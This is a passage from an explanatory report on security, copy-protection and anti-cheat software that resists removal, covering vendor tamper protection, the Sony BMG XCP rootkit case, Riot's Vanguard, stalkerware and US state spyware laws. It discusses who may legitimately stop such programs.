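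SentinelOne faced the same choice with its approval setting for upgrades. It turned the setting on for new customers and left it off for existing ones, whose deployment tools might otherwise have stopped working. Existing customers stayed exposed until they acted on the company's advice. Sophos turns its protection on by default for everyone because it thinks many organisations lack the time or expertise to secure their systems themselves.

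### Lost passwords and disconnected computers

If software requires proof of authority before it can be shut down, the rightful owner can lose that proof. Broadcom's *Tamper Protection Password History is Currently Removed when the Group is Deleted* describes such a case in its Carbon Black security product. When a customer deleted a group of computers from the server, the server deleted their passwords too. The customer could then no longer uninstall the software in the normal way from any computer that still had it, despite still having the authority to do so.

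Offline computers cause related problems. A laptop that has been offline since before a password change still requires the old password, so ThreatDown warns customers to keep previous passwords. By default, SentinelOne's console hides devices after 21 days offline, but the security company Guardz explains that an administrator can display them again and copy the passphrase. CrowdStrike's token works on an offline device, which implies that the software can check it without contacting the server. Microsoft's troubleshooting mode needs a connection because it starts with a command from the portal.

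Vendors must also decide what happens when a customer deletes a device from the console. Sophos customers used to need a password to remove the software from a deleted device, and Sophos' *Tamper Protection* states that the company stores this password for 120 days after the deletion. On current versions of Windows, customers no longer need it. Sophos' *Deleted and expired devices* explains that deleting a device turns off tamper protection and all other protection on it, so anyone with the ordinary right to remove programs can uninstall what is left. The same happens when the licence expires.

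Unlike Sophos, Microsoft keeps tamper protection on when a device leaves Defender's business service, because it treats this as the normal state for a computer that no organisation manages. Control then returns to the local administrator. Sophos's arrangement prevents customers from being locked out, but it leaves a computer unprotected if someone forgets to pay a bill or deletes the wrong entry. Microsoft's arrangement keeps the computer safer but gives the owner a little more to do.

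Even an owner who has lost nothing may be unable to get the proof needed to switch the software off. On 29 May 2025, a software fault cut off SentinelOne's online services, and most of its commercial customers could not log in to the console for about six hours. SentinelOne (2025) said that their computers remained protected, since the software on each machine can work without the console. Customers want this in almost every outage, but one whose copy of the software was misbehaving that afternoon could not have approved its removal or looked up the passphrase. Organisations can prepare by keeping a few passphrases offline, for instance in a safe, if they accept that someone may break into it.

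### Five parties and one computer

The table shows who gains and loses the power to stop the security program on one of the council's Windows computers under three arrangements. In the first column, the program has no tamper protection. In the second, the program is Defender, with tamper protection set on the machine itself, as on a home PC. No console manages the computer in either case. In the third, the council manages Defender centrally. The table covers only the intended ways of stopping the program, not attacks on the kernel.

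| Who | No tamper protection | Local setting | Central management |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk, an ordinary user | Can stop nothing | Can stop nothing | Can stop nothing |
| The technician, a local administrator | Can stop, reconfigure or uninstall the program | Can switch tamper protection off in the Windows Security app and then change the settings | Cannot change locked settings unless the console opens troubleshooting mode |
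| An intruder with the technician's password | Can do all that the technician can | Can do the same with control of the screen, but malware acting alone cannot | Faces the same limits as the technician |
| The console's administrator | Has no connection to this computer | Has no connection to this computer | Can lift the protection on this computer or on all of them |
| The vendor | Can change the program through an update | Can change the program through an update | Can change the program through an update, and also runs the console |

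The technician and the intruder have almost the same powers in every column. Central management takes the power to stop the program away from both and gives it to the console's administrator, but it doesn't help the computer tell the two apart. The protection lasts only as long as the intruder doesn't have the administrator's password.

The local setting is the only arrangement that treats the two differently, and only slightly. Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* says that an administrator can still change the settings in the Windows Security app, while other apps cannot. This stops malware that tries to make the change by itself, but not a person who has taken control of the technician's session and can click the same switch. That may be enough for a home user, whose usual danger is a malicious download, but it would be a poor choice for an office that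 expects attacks by ransomware crews.

On a Mac that isn't centrally managed, a local administrator can withdraw the disk access that Defender needs, because macOS, rather than Defender, controls that permission. Microsoft therefore recommends that organisations grant this access through a device management service.

### The console and the vendor as targets

Once the power to stop the software moves to the console, attackers have a reason to target the console. In 2023, the BlackCat ransomware gang used a stolen one-time password to get into a victim's Sophos Central account, turned off tamper protection and changed the security policies, according to SC Media's *New Sphynx encryptor used in ALPHV/BlackCat attacks against Azure Storage*. TechRadar's *Azure cloud storage hacked with stolen Microsoft accounts* adds that the gang took this code, the account's second login factor, from the victim's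 password manager through its browser extension, and later encrypted 39 cloud storage accounts. Sophos's software worked as intended, since the command to turn off protection came from the right console.

An attacker with access to a management console may not need to turn off the security software. On 11 March 2026, attackers hit Stryker, an American maker of medical technology. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said they used the company's device management service to erase thousands of machines remotely. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, put the number above 200,000, but attackers have reason to exaggerate. Such services normally include remote erasure so that a company can wipe a lost laptop, but an attacker can use it to do as much harm as ransomware.

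A week later, CISA (2026), the American government's cybersecurity agency, recommended that organisations protect these systems by giving each administrator only the permissions the job requires and using login methods that a fake website cannot capture. It also recommended that a second administrator approve sensitive actions, such as erasing devices or changing configurations. The second approval does the most to protect the authorised stop, because one stolen account is no longer enough to trigger it, however convincing the thief's proof looks. But it requires two people to be available, and the council has only one technician.

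The vendor's power is harder to limit. Tamper protection keeps Defender's updates running so that nobody on the machine can cut off the supply of new threat descriptions, and Microsoft can use the same channel to alter the protection itself. It made one such small change when customers were confused about a setting for scanning network files. Microsoft says that after an update, tamper protection no longer locked that setting. The change was harmless and probably welcome, but it altered what local administrators could do on customers' computers, and Microsoft didn't need any customer's password to make it.

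A customer has little protection against a mistake by the vendor or an intruder inside it. The council can have a second administrator approve changes in its own console, but it has no say in the vendor's next update. To move to another vendor, it must first remove the old software using whatever authorised stop the old vendor has provided.

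## Copy protection and anti-cheat software that resist the machine's owner

A one-time token or passphrase can help the town council keep an intruder from switching off its security software. It would not help a film studio or game company, because the customer they fear usually owns the computer and would hold the token.

### The man at the end

Copy protection and anti-cheat software has to resist the owner of the computer it runs on. Researchers call this the *man-at-the-end* problem, the "end" being that computer. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker with full control of the computer, who can examine and alter the program on disk and while it runs, and can turn off some of the operating system's security features. An intruder in a company's network typically starts with far less access and doesn't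 own the machines.

Unlike the intruder at the council, the owner of a home computer has authority over it as well as privilege. That authority doesn't extend to the film or the online match, but the computer can't reliably enforce this limit on the person who controls it. A publisher therefore can't reserve an authorised stop for someone other than the owner, because the owner can alter the program that checks the password or token.

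Canavese and colleagues conclude that a publisher can rely only on protections inside its own software and on servers it controls. Those inside the software include obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it works as before but is harder to understand, and checks that make the program quit if someone examines it with a debugger. An attacker with a copy at home has plenty of time to defeat these protections, so they are meant to make the attack slow and expensive. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) counts a protection as successful if it prevents more lost income than it costs the publisher, which a delay alone may achieve. For instance, a game that earns most of its money in the first month mainly needs protection for that month.

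Publishers can't easily tell how long the protection software they buy will delay attackers. According to Canavese and colleagues, the field has no generally accepted way to evaluate this software, and most vendors' licences forbid customers to publish the results of trying to break it.

A publisher can protect a program better if the program has to connect to the publisher's server. The publisher can keep part of the program on the server and send it only when the program runs, or it can require proof that nobody has altered the program and cut off the connection if the proof fails. The owner can still do anything to the copy at home but has no control over the server. This works for online games, because players need the company's server anyway, but not for music CDs, which have to play in a kitchen or a car without a connection.

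### What Sony BMG's CDs installed

Music CDs store songs in a format that any player can read, and encrypting the songs would make the discs useless in ordinary players. As Felten and Halderman explain in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* (2006), a record company that wanted to stop copying therefore had to install software on the buyer's computer to interfere with reading the disc. Such software has no value to the buyer, so its designer has to get it onto the computers of people who don't want it and then keep them from removing it. Spyware designers have the same two problems, and Felten and Halderman argue that this is why CD copy protection ended up using spyware's methods.

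Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record company, sold more than 100 titles with such software, according to the *Complaint* (2007) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In April 2005, Sony BMG began selling discs with XCP, a program made by the British company First 4 Internet. About 3 million discs carried XCP, and about 14 million others carried one of two versions of a competing program, MediaMax.

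Buyers could not play these discs on a Windows computer until they accepted a licence and installed the software. The software then limited them to three copies of the disc and let them transfer songs only to certain portable players, which did not include the iPod. If the computer was online, the music player on every XCP disc also sent the computer's internet address and a number identifying the album to a server. If buyers rejected the licence, the software ejected the disc. But the newer version of MediaMax had already put some of its files on the computer before they answered, and it left them there.

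XCP came with another component that hid it. Mark Russinovich, then an independent researcher, discovered this by accident in October 2005 while testing his own rootkit detector, which found a hidden folder, several hidden drivers and a hidden application. He traced them to First 4 Internet and then to a CD he had bought, the Van Zant brothers' *Get Right with the Man*. He published the discovery on his blog on 31 October, and Hettinga (2005) forwarded the full text to a cryptography mailing list under the title *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*.

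One of the drivers intercepted requests to the kernel for lists of files, settings and running programs, and removed every item whose name began with a certain prefix. XCP's background program was named "Plug and Play Device Manager", which made it look like part of Windows. Russinovich found that it kept running after he closed the music player. It inspected every running program every two seconds and used one or two per cent of the processor's time.

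In *Sony aims at pirates*, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Christian Science Monitor that the licence mentioned copy protection but not a rootkit. Buyers had agreed to install copy protection, but they could not have known from the licence that it would hide from them.

### What happened to owners who removed it

XCP did not appear in Windows' list of installed programs, and Russinovich found no uninstaller on the disc or on First 4 Internet's website. After he deleted the hidden components himself and restarted the computer, the CD drive stopped working. XCP had placed a driver between Windows and the drive, and Windows will not start a device if a driver registered for it is missing.

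Russinovich knew Windows well enough to repair the damage, but he warned that most users who found the hidden files would cripple their computers by taking the obvious step of deleting them. California's complaint against Sony BMG, summarised in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*, alleged that buyers frequently suffered such damage. Nothing in Russinovich's account suggests that First 4 Internet intended the damage as a penalty, and he blamed poor programming for much of what he found. He also noticed that the drivers loaded even in Safe Mode, the reduced version of Windows that people use to repair a computer that won't start. If a fault in one of those drivers had stopped Windows from starting, the owner would have found it very hard to recover the machine.

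XCP relied on concealment, but it also hid any other program that adopted the same prefix. According to Felten and Halderman, a program needed no special privileges to do this. Within about a week of the disclosure, Engadget's *Sony's DRM aids cheating in World of Warcraft* (2005) reported that World of Warcraft players were using XCP to hide their cheats from Warden, the game's anti-cheat program. Malware writers began to exploit it too, according to Digital Trends.

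Owners who wanted to remove the software properly had to ask for an uninstaller. According to Felten and Halderman, XCP's required them to fill in a web form, wait days for an email, fill in a second form, install more software and wait again. They then received a link that worked for a limited time and on only one computer.

Sony BMG and First 4 Internet at first played the matter down. After researchers published further problems with XCP and MediaMax in the first half of November 2005, Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs, offered buyers unprotected replacements and released uninstallers without the earlier conditions. But each program's new uninstaller left behind a faulty component that would let a malicious website run its own code on the owner's computer.

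### The settlement with the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC announced a settlement with Sony BMG in January 2007 after a unanimous vote. The FTC's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, summed up the agency's position by saying, "Consumers' computers belong to them." The FTC made the settlement final at the end of June, and Sony BMG did not admit breaking the law.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) sets out the terms. Sony BMG had to state the limits on copying and use on the packaging and on the screen, and get the buyer's consent before installing anything. It could no longer install copy protection that kept people from readily finding or removing it, whether by hiding files, giving them misleading names or misrepresenting their purpose. It also had to supply a reasonable and effective way to uninstall the software. The uninstaller could leave behind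 only the file that counted copies, and only if Sony BMG disclosed this beforehand and the file did no harm.

The order also required Sony BMG to reimburse buyers up to $150 for repairs to computers damaged by attempts to remove XCP before an uninstaller was readily available. Buyers could exchange their discs until the end of June 2007. For two years, the company had to provide free uninstallers and security patches, and it had to pay search engines to direct people to the warnings. It could still sell its stock of MediaMax discs, but those with the newer version had to carry a notice about the security flaw on the packaging. The order normally lasts 20 years.

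In a letter replying to a public comment, the FTC explained that it considered it unfair for Sony BMG to install the software without adequate notice and consent, and to hide it so that owners had trouble removing it. The FTC had not accused the company of failing to test the software.

Copy protection itself remained legal. Sony BMG could still refuse to let a disc play on a computer unless the buyer installed the software, as long as the packaging disclosed this. But it could not resist a buyer who later decided to remove the software.

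The Los Angeles Times' *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) argued that the ban on hiding copy protection made it almost certain that people would get around it, because they could find it more easily. This was probably correct for CDs, since the songs were readable without the software and an owner who removed it lost nothing. By then Sony BMG had given up copy-protected CDs, at least temporarily.

### Why Vanguard starts with the computer

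Riot Games, which makes the online games *Valorant* and *League of Legends*, can withhold access to its games. Its anti-cheat software, Vanguard, has a part that runs alongside the game, a kernel driver and a part on Riot's servers. The part alongside the game treats a computer as untrusted unless it recognises the driver, and "untrusted machines cannot play VALORANT", according to *A Message About Vanguard From Our Security & Privacy Teams* (Hymes, Hillick and colleagues, 2020).

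Riot's Vanguard uses a driver because a cheat inside the kernel can feed false information to any program outside it. Other anti-cheat products have drivers, but PC Gamer's *Genshin Impact's kernel-level anti-cheat no longer runs after you close the game* reports that two common ones, BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat, run only while a game is open. Vanguard's driver has started with Windows since 2020. Koskinas, who leads Riot's anti-cheat work, explains why in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* (2026). A cheat could exploit a flawed driver to get into the kernel before the game starts and then remove the evidence, so an anti-cheat program that started afterwards would find nothing. Makers of anti-malware software had the same problem with rootkits that loaded early.

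Vanguard's driver keeps a list of flawed drivers that cheaters often use. Koskinas writes that Vanguard unloads itself if one of them appears. If Vanguard is still running when the player opens the game, Riot takes this as evidence that the kernel has not been compromised since Windows started. A cheater who stops Vanguard can't play the game, so Riot doesn't need to make the driver impossible to stop, as long as it can tell that someone has stopped it.

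In 2020, after complaints about Vanguard, Valorant's anti-cheat software, Riot added an icon near the Windows clock that lets players exit or uninstall it, as PC Gamer reported in *Valorant's anti-cheat system can now be disabled from the taskbar*. Riot suggests doing this if Vanguard interferes with another program. The player then can't play again until the computer has restarted, because Vanguard has no record of what happened while it was off. Koskinas, writing under a pen name in */dev: Vanguard x LoL* (2024), called this a reboot to "recertify" the machine.

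Riot's pages give conflicting accounts of whether uninstalling a game also removes Vanguard. According to Riot Games' *Uninstalling and Disabling Riot Vanguard*, uninstalling *Valorant* leaves Vanguard on the computer, and the player has to remove it separately. Riot Games' *Riot Vanguard FAQ (League of Legends)* states that Vanguard is removed automatically once the player has uninstalled every game that needs it. Automatic removal is better for owners, who may not remember that a game they deleted had installed a driver.

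### The change in 2026

In June 2026 Riot introduced an optional mode in which the driver loads when a Riot game starts and unloads when the game closes. Microsoft had made this possible by adding a record of loaded drivers to Windows. Each time a driver loads, Windows adds its name and fingerprint to a running total held in the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip or a protected part of the processor. Software can add to this total but can't go back and change it without breaking the record. Vanguard can therefore start late and still find out whether a flawed driver loaded earlier.

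Vanguard can stay off at startup only if the computer has a recent version of Windows 11 and several security features switched on, including one that checks the software that starts Windows and one that restricts what attached devices can read from memory. Koskinas reports that about 35% of Riot's players already met these conditions at launch and about 3% had hardware that never could. Most of the others would have to change settings in their firmware, and he warns them to read the manufacturer's instructions first because mistakes are easy to make. TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup* adds that the required features can slow games slightly and may stop some older device drivers from working. Vanguard still starts with the computer for players who do nothing.

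The new mode relies on a form of tamper evidence instead of a driver that has to keep running from start-up. It only partly fits the man-at-the-end model, in which the publisher can trust nothing on the customer's machine except its own software, because Riot now relies on Windows and on a chip inside that machine. The owner can still turn the features off, but Riot can detect this and require the driver at start-up again. Koskinas says Riot may add further checks, and that they will remain optional except for players at the highest ranks, in the most competitive settings or on unusual devices.

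### An anti-cheat program that outlasted its game

The game *Genshin Impact* came out on 28 September 2020, and players soon noticed that its anti-cheat program, which also had a driver in the kernel, kept running after they closed the game. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Genshin Impact removes controversial anti-cheat system*, it kept running even after they uninstalled the game. Players complained about slower computers and their privacy.

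The game's developer, miHoYo, replied that the program kept running to block certain cheating tools that operate while the game is closed, and that it only read system information, without saving or uploading any. GameRevolution's *Genshin Impact anti-cheat is changing after controversial privacy issues* quoted the company as promising a change "within the next 30 hours". PC Gamer took this to mean that the program would run for 30 hours after a player closed the game, but the 30 hours look more like a deadline for the change. The complaints continued, and miHoYo soon announced that the program would stop immediately when a player closed or uninstalled the game. The company apologised, and players confirmed that the change worked.

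MiHoYo's explanation resembles Riot's argument for starting Vanguard early, since both companies worried about what cheaters might do between games. But that concern can't justify running the program after someone has uninstalled the game, because there are no matches left to protect. MiHoYo also stopped the practice within days, so it probably didn't consider it essential.

### Refusing to stop and withdrawing a service

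Some of this software *resists shutdown*, meaning that it keeps running, hides or obstructs its removal after the owner has decided to end it. XCP did this, and so did *Genshin Impact*'s anti-cheat program at first, whether by design or through carelessness. Other software stops when the owner tells it to, but the publisher then *withdraws a service*, such as access to an online match. With Vanguard, the owner can stop the software, but Riot then withdraws access to the game.

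The difference determines what the owner loses. A person who removes Vanguard loses access to two games but keeps full control of the computer. Riot has authority over who may use its servers, and the player has authority over what runs on their own computer. People with XCP on their computers had that authority too, but the software took away their practical ability to exercise it.

Withdrawing a service can still put heavy pressure on people. When Riot brought Vanguard to *League of Legends* in 2024, players had to accept a kernel driver or leave a game that many had played for years. Players on the Linux operating system couldn't accept it, because Vanguard doesn't run there. Riot counted just over 800 of them on one day and decided that supporting them wasn't worth the risk of cheating. If a publisher required its driver for something more important than a game, such as access to a person's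 own documents, the owner would have little real choice.

The method also has limited use outside games, because it works only when the publisher controls something the owner wants and can check the machine before providing it. Endpoint protection has nothing like that to withhold from a ransomware crew.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

The publishers' best argument is that cheating harms other players, who can't protect themselves by changing a setting on their own computers. According to Koskinas, before Vanguard arrived in *League of Legends*, as many as one game in 15 worldwide, and one in five in some regions, included a player using automated play. At their most effective, these players won about 80% of their ranked games. Banning them did little good because a new account cost about two dollars. Riot once let cheaters get their accounts back by apologising in writing, and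 it banned 91% of those accounts again within six months.

By June 2026, Koskinas put the share of ranked matches with a cheater at about 0.7% across both games on PCs. The earlier figure isn't directly comparable, because it covered all *League* games and included automated accounts as well as cheating players. Riot also produces both numbers and can't count cheats it fails to detect, but the gap between them is still large.

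Critics object that the publisher benefits while the risk falls on a machine it doesn't own. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes the general case in *Who Owns Your Computer?*, calling technology oppressive when its makers design it to serve others "over the owner's objection". In 2020 Vanguard blocked a flawed driver that controlled keyboard lighting, because cheaters were using it to get into the kernel. The block also affected keyboard owners who had done nothing wrong, and it remained until the manufacturer released a new version. Anti-cheat software's own kernel driver can also have flaws, and criminals later reused the one from *Genshin Impact*. Riot pays researchers who report flaws in Vanguard, and the game store Steam now requires publishers to disclose kernel-level anti-cheat, but neither measure compensates owners whose computers are harmed.

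The harm that cheating does to other players is a good reason to require a check before a ranked match, but a weaker reason to keep a driver running all day on a computer used mostly for other things. Riot's strongest defence of the all-day driver was that it had no other way to learn what had happened before the game started. That defence no longer holds for the roughly one third of its players' computers that qualify for the new mode, but Riot still leaves their owners to find the button and turn the mode on.

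## What separates protective software from malware that resists removal

A well-made security program for Windows and a well-made rootkit both start before most other software, run partly in the kernel and keep running when an administrator tries to stop them. A technician who knew only these three things about a program couldn't tell whether it was protecting the computer or had compromised it.

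Microsoft has to distinguish protective software from malware that resists removal, because Defender removes such malware and also resists removal itself. In an older notice, which Ink copied to a security forum in *MPC*, the company acknowledged that the technology that makes some software unwanted also appears in antivirus programs. In its current criteria, Microsoft tells Windows users, "You must be able to start, stop, or otherwise revoke authorization to software." On the same page, it lists tools that disable or uninstall security software as a threat. Both rules make sense, but security software can follow both only if it lets only some people stop it.

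### Counting a rootkit's features

A longer list of technical features might separate the two. Dorner and Klausner (2024) applied such a list to anti-cheat software in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*. They took seven properties from earlier research on rootkits and gave each program one point for every property it had. They considered a program with four or more points "rootkit-like".

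They examined four products that protected some of the most popular online games in January 2023, and also considered how much controversy each had caused among players. The products were BattlEye, Easy Anti-Cheat, Riot's Vanguard and one from FACEIT, an independent platform that runs ranked leagues for games such as *Counter-Strike*. For comparison, they scored Flame, a rootkit that Kaspersky discovered in the Middle East in 2012.

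| Property | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: hides from other programs or from analysis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Virtualisation: wraps its code so that outsiders can't easily read it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Time of execution: starts with the operating system or before it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remote access: lets someone elsewhere control the computer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
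| Information exfiltration: sends data from the computer to others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network manipulation: intercepts or disguises network traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Removability: is hard to remove completely | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

All four anti-cheat products scored one point for virtualisation and one for sending data, two short of the four needed to count as rootkit-like. FACEIT and Vanguard reached four with one point for starting when Windows starts and one for evasion. Vanguard hides parts of the game's memory from other programs. FACEIT refuses to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers often use to study suspicious software. FACEIT received a fifth point because it gave players no clear instructions for removing it completely or for undoing the changes it required.

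The scores depend heavily on a few judgements. Dorner and Klausner weight all seven properties equally and give no particular reason for setting the threshold at four. They mention that Riot can disable and uninstall Vanguard remotely if someone finds a serious flaw, but they don't count this as remote access. If they did, Vanguard would tie with FACEIT and Flame. They gave BattlEye a point for remote access because it sends so much information to its server, although they already count this under exfiltration.

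The evidence is also uneven. Dorner and Klausner relied on published analyses by security researchers and cheat developers. Cheat developers know these products well but are hardly impartial. Riot and FACEIT keep many details secret, and Dorner and Klausner assumed that FACEIT has features nobody has described. Because they awarded a point only where the evidence was clear, a secretive company could score lower than an open one with the same software.

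At least one score has since changed for some players. Riot's optional new mode, which Notebookcheck dates to 24 June 2026, lets Vanguard start with the game instead of with Windows. Vanguard would lose a point and drop below the line on computers that use this mode, but stay above it on those that don't. The mode also requires Windows' memory integrity feature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat*. When Dorner and Klausner examined FACEIT, its instructions to players were to turn that feature off, which considerably weakened their computers' security. This finding is more useful than the total score because players can act on it.

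The larger problem is that FACEIT and Flame have the same total. Players installed FACEIT to join a league, whereas nobody chose to install Flame, and none of the seven properties covers this difference. The council's endpoint protection could also reach four points, since it starts early, sends reports to a server, accepts commands from a console and is hard to remove. Such a list can show how much harm a program could do if misused, but the council also needs to know who controls it.

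### A staff laptop, a partner's phone and a forgotten guard

Five other facts might distinguish protective software from malware: whether the program has a good purpose, whether someone consented to it, whether its maker disclosed what it does, whether people can remove it, and whose interest it serves.

A good purpose is the easiest of these to fake. Microsoft's list of malware includes "rogue security software", which pretends to protect a computer and then typically asks for money. Even a sincere purpose isn't enough. Someone who broke into the council's computers to repair a security flaw would still be an intruder, even though the repair served the council's interest. Conversely, a player may reasonably accept anti-cheat software even though it mainly serves the game company and other players.

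Consent, disclosure and removability are more promising tests, but each depends on who must consent, be told or be able to remove the program. Suppose a council gives a clerk a laptop with endpoint protection. The clerk never agreed to the program, except perhaps by taking the job, and can't remove it. It still isn't malware, because the council owns the laptop, chose the program and can remove it through its management console.

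The clerk has some claims too. If the program also records private messages, the council should at least tell the clerk, who has a stake in privacy even on someone else's machine. If the clerk works on a personal laptop, the council's position is much weaker. It can ask the clerk to install the program and can keep the laptop off its network if the clerk refuses, much as Riot keeps players without Vanguard out of its games. But the clerk owns the laptop and should be able to remove the program at any time.

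Ownership is less helpful for telling protective software from malware when the device is a family member's phone. Stalkerware is commercial software that people use to monitor someone else's phone, often in secret. Villegas Bravo and Butler (2025) explain in *The Fight to Protect Our Phones*, a report from an American privacy group, that it can monitor a phone continuously and switch on its microphone, but that the installer typically needs to have the phone in hand. Sellers advertise it for monitoring employees, partners and children. A mother might use a program to check that her eight-year-old has reached school, and a man might use the same program, just as hard to remove, to track his wife.

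The husband consents to the program, and he may have bought his wife's phone and may pay the bill, but none of this gives him the right to track another adult. Telling her about the program wouldn't solve the problem if he forbade her to remove it, because he would still be controlling her. The mother has a better claim because parents make many decisions for a young child, although that claim weakens as the child grows up. Villegas Bravo and Butler define spyware as giving remote access without the consent or knowledge of "the device owner, user, and/or administrator". That definition works well when these are all one person, but it doesn't settle whose consent is missing when they are a husband and wife.

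People can also forget a decision they once made freely. Suppose a woman installed a strict security program on her home computer four years ago and chose a password for removing it, but has since forgotten both the program and the password. When she finds an unfamiliar program that won't let her uninstall it, she reasonably takes it for malware. The program had a good purpose, the maker disclosed everything and she consented, so the only test it can fail is whether she can remove it. If the maker lets her prove that the computer is hers and then removes the program, she loses an hour. If not, she is permanently bound by the consent she gave four years ago, which she probably never intended.

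Anti-cheat software can stay on a computer after its game is removed. A reader commenting on GamingOnLinux's *Steam games will now need to fully disclose kernel level anti cheat* (2024) described uninstalling the demo of *Delta Force* and finding three services from its anti-cheat program still on the computer, though they weren't running. A player who doesn't check the list of services might never notice them. Disclosure at installation can't prevent this, so a program also needs to stay visible for as long as it remains on the machine.

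### Microsoft's and McAfee's rules

Microsoft's criteria for unwanted software cover most of these points. A program should show the user what it does and whether it is active, and get the user's consent before installing itself. It shouldn't hide, and it shouldn't reinstall anything without permission. It should also have a straightforward uninstaller that works through the usual Windows features.

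The criteria use the word "you", whose meaning is simple enough on a home computer. On the clerk's laptop, centrally managed Defender would break Microsoft's rule if "you" meant the clerk. The rule makes sense only if "you" means whoever is in charge of the device. Microsoft's treatment of other programs supports this reading, since it classifies torrent programs and cryptocurrency miners as potentially unwanted only on business computers. People may choose to run them on a home computer, but in an office the employer makes that choice.

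McAfee's *Potentially Unwanted Programs (PUP) Policy* has similar rules. Software must not hide its presence or make itself harder to uninstall, and its uninstaller must remove every working part. But McAfee lets software disguise its files within the limits of "reasonable DRM protection", so the wrapped code that earned all four anti-cheat products a point might pass. Both companies sell security software and write these rules themselves, so they have more reason than legislatures to favour a definition that their own products satisfy.

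### State laws against spyware

The *Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act*, in California's Business and Professions Code, protects both an owner's power to remove software and the security software an owner uses to keep others out. People and companies that aren't "authorized users" of a computer may not use intentionally deceptive means to make software return after an authorized user has properly removed it. They also may not knowingly mislead anyone into believing that some action will uninstall it. The same section, which FindLaw gives in the wording current in January 2025, forbids them to disable security software by deception.

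An authorised user is the computer's owner, or someone the owner or lessee allows to use it. A company whose only permission comes from a licence agreement doesn't qualify. Under this definition, a record company couldn't gain an owner's rights over a computer just because the buyer of a CD clicked "accept".

Because the law is concerned with deception, it can also treat programs differently even when they work the same way. Absolute's firmware reinstalls the company's agent after someone deletes it. This resembles what California forbids, but the customer activated the feature so that the agent would return, and a thief who deletes it isn't an authorised user. A company that secretly used the same mechanism against a laptop's owner would probably break the law.

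Texas is stricter about concealment. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Unauthorized Interference with Installation or Disabling of Computer Software* (2007) also prohibits renaming software, moving it, or creating deceptive file names to keep the owner from finding and removing it. Sony BMG's XCP hid itself in much the same way in 2005.

These laws make exceptions for software companies, internet providers and similar businesses when they monitor or interact with a computer for security purposes. The scope of the exception differs between states:

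- In California, it doesn't cover the section on deceptive reinstallation and false promises of removal.
- In Texas, according to the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Exceptions to Applicability of Chapter* (2007), it doesn't cover deceptive reinstallation or concealment.
- In Washington, the Revised Code of Washington's *Computer Spyware* keeps its ban on deceptively preventing an owner from disabling software, even for security companies.
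- In Arizona, the Arizona Legislature's *Prohibited activities; applicability* exempts security work from the whole section, including the ban on deceptive reinstallation.

Surprisingly, the first three states still exempt security work from another rule, which forbids continuing an installation after the user has declined it. But a security company there can't rely on the exception if it tricks owners out of removing its product, and honest companies don't need to trick them. Arizona's broader exception protects owners less and is hard to justify, since a vendor can refuse an intruder's commands without deceiving the owner.

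Villegas Bravo and Butler think state "spyware" laws are a poor tool against government surveillance, because most of them deal with tracking people's browsing for advertising. They also criticise a model bill that several states have adopted, because it exempts software for detecting illegal activity, which could include police spyware. Their report is about government surveillance, but the laws also leave gaps in protection for private victims. California's law protects only people who use a computer mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it wouldn't normally cover the council's laptops. A husband who owns his wife's device also appears to escape the law's main bans, since an owner is an authorised user. Wiretapping laws may still apply to him, because they also criminalise unlawful interception by private citizens.

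The law may also leave enforcement to someone other than the computer's owner. In Washington, the attorney general can sue for actual damages or $100,000 per violation, whichever is greater. So can software companies and the owners of websites or trademarks, if a violation harms them in that capacity. The provision doesn't give the computer's owner the same right.

### What Steam tells buyers

In October 2024, Valve, which runs the game store Steam, began requiring developers to disclose on a game's store page if the game installs anti-cheat software in the kernel. According to GamingOnLinux, Valve checks the notices when it reviews new games, and the rule also applies to games already on sale. Disclosure remains optional for anti-cheat software that runs outside the kernel or on a server. Valve said players had been asking for more openness about anti-cheat software and anything else a game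 installs.

The notice can also warn that anti-cheat software stays behind when the player uninstalls the game, which Valve says happens with some older games. This can remind players of software they have forgotten, provided they read the game's page again years later. New buyers benefit more because they can decline the game before paying for it, while someone who bought it in 2020 learns what they have already installed. The rule doesn't require developers to make the software easier to remove or limit how strongly it may resist removal.

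### The person entitled to remove it

The company rules and state laws also depend on whether the person entitled to remove a program knows it is there, has agreed to it and can get rid of it. They set no limit on resistance as such. The council's endpoint protection may defeat an intruder with full administrator privileges and still meet these conditions. A browser toolbar that returns under a false name after its owner deletes it does not meet them, even if a technician could remove it in a minute.

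The facts that separate protective software from malware are therefore largely outside the program. Code can't establish that a phone belongs to a wife rather than a child, or that a forgetful owner is telling the truth about a lost password. The stronger the resistance, the more harm a mistake about those facts can do. The toolbar is a nuisance on the wrong person's computer, but a program that survives a new hard drive can leave the rightful owner with a machine they can't fully control and no way to remove the program except through the company that made it.

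## How often attackers switch protection off

Tamper protection can lock rightful owners out of their own machines, so it matters how much security they get in return. A vendor who says it works could mean that it stops casual interference, delays a skilled intruder until somebody responds, or defeats the intruder altogether. There is good evidence that it stops casual interference, but the evidence about skilled intruders is patchier, and much of it comes from companies that sell the protection.

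### Almost 90 tools

In March 2026 ESET published its study of EDR killers, based on almost 90 that its researchers had tracked in real intrusions. Gangs of every size used them. ESET sorted most of the tools by method:

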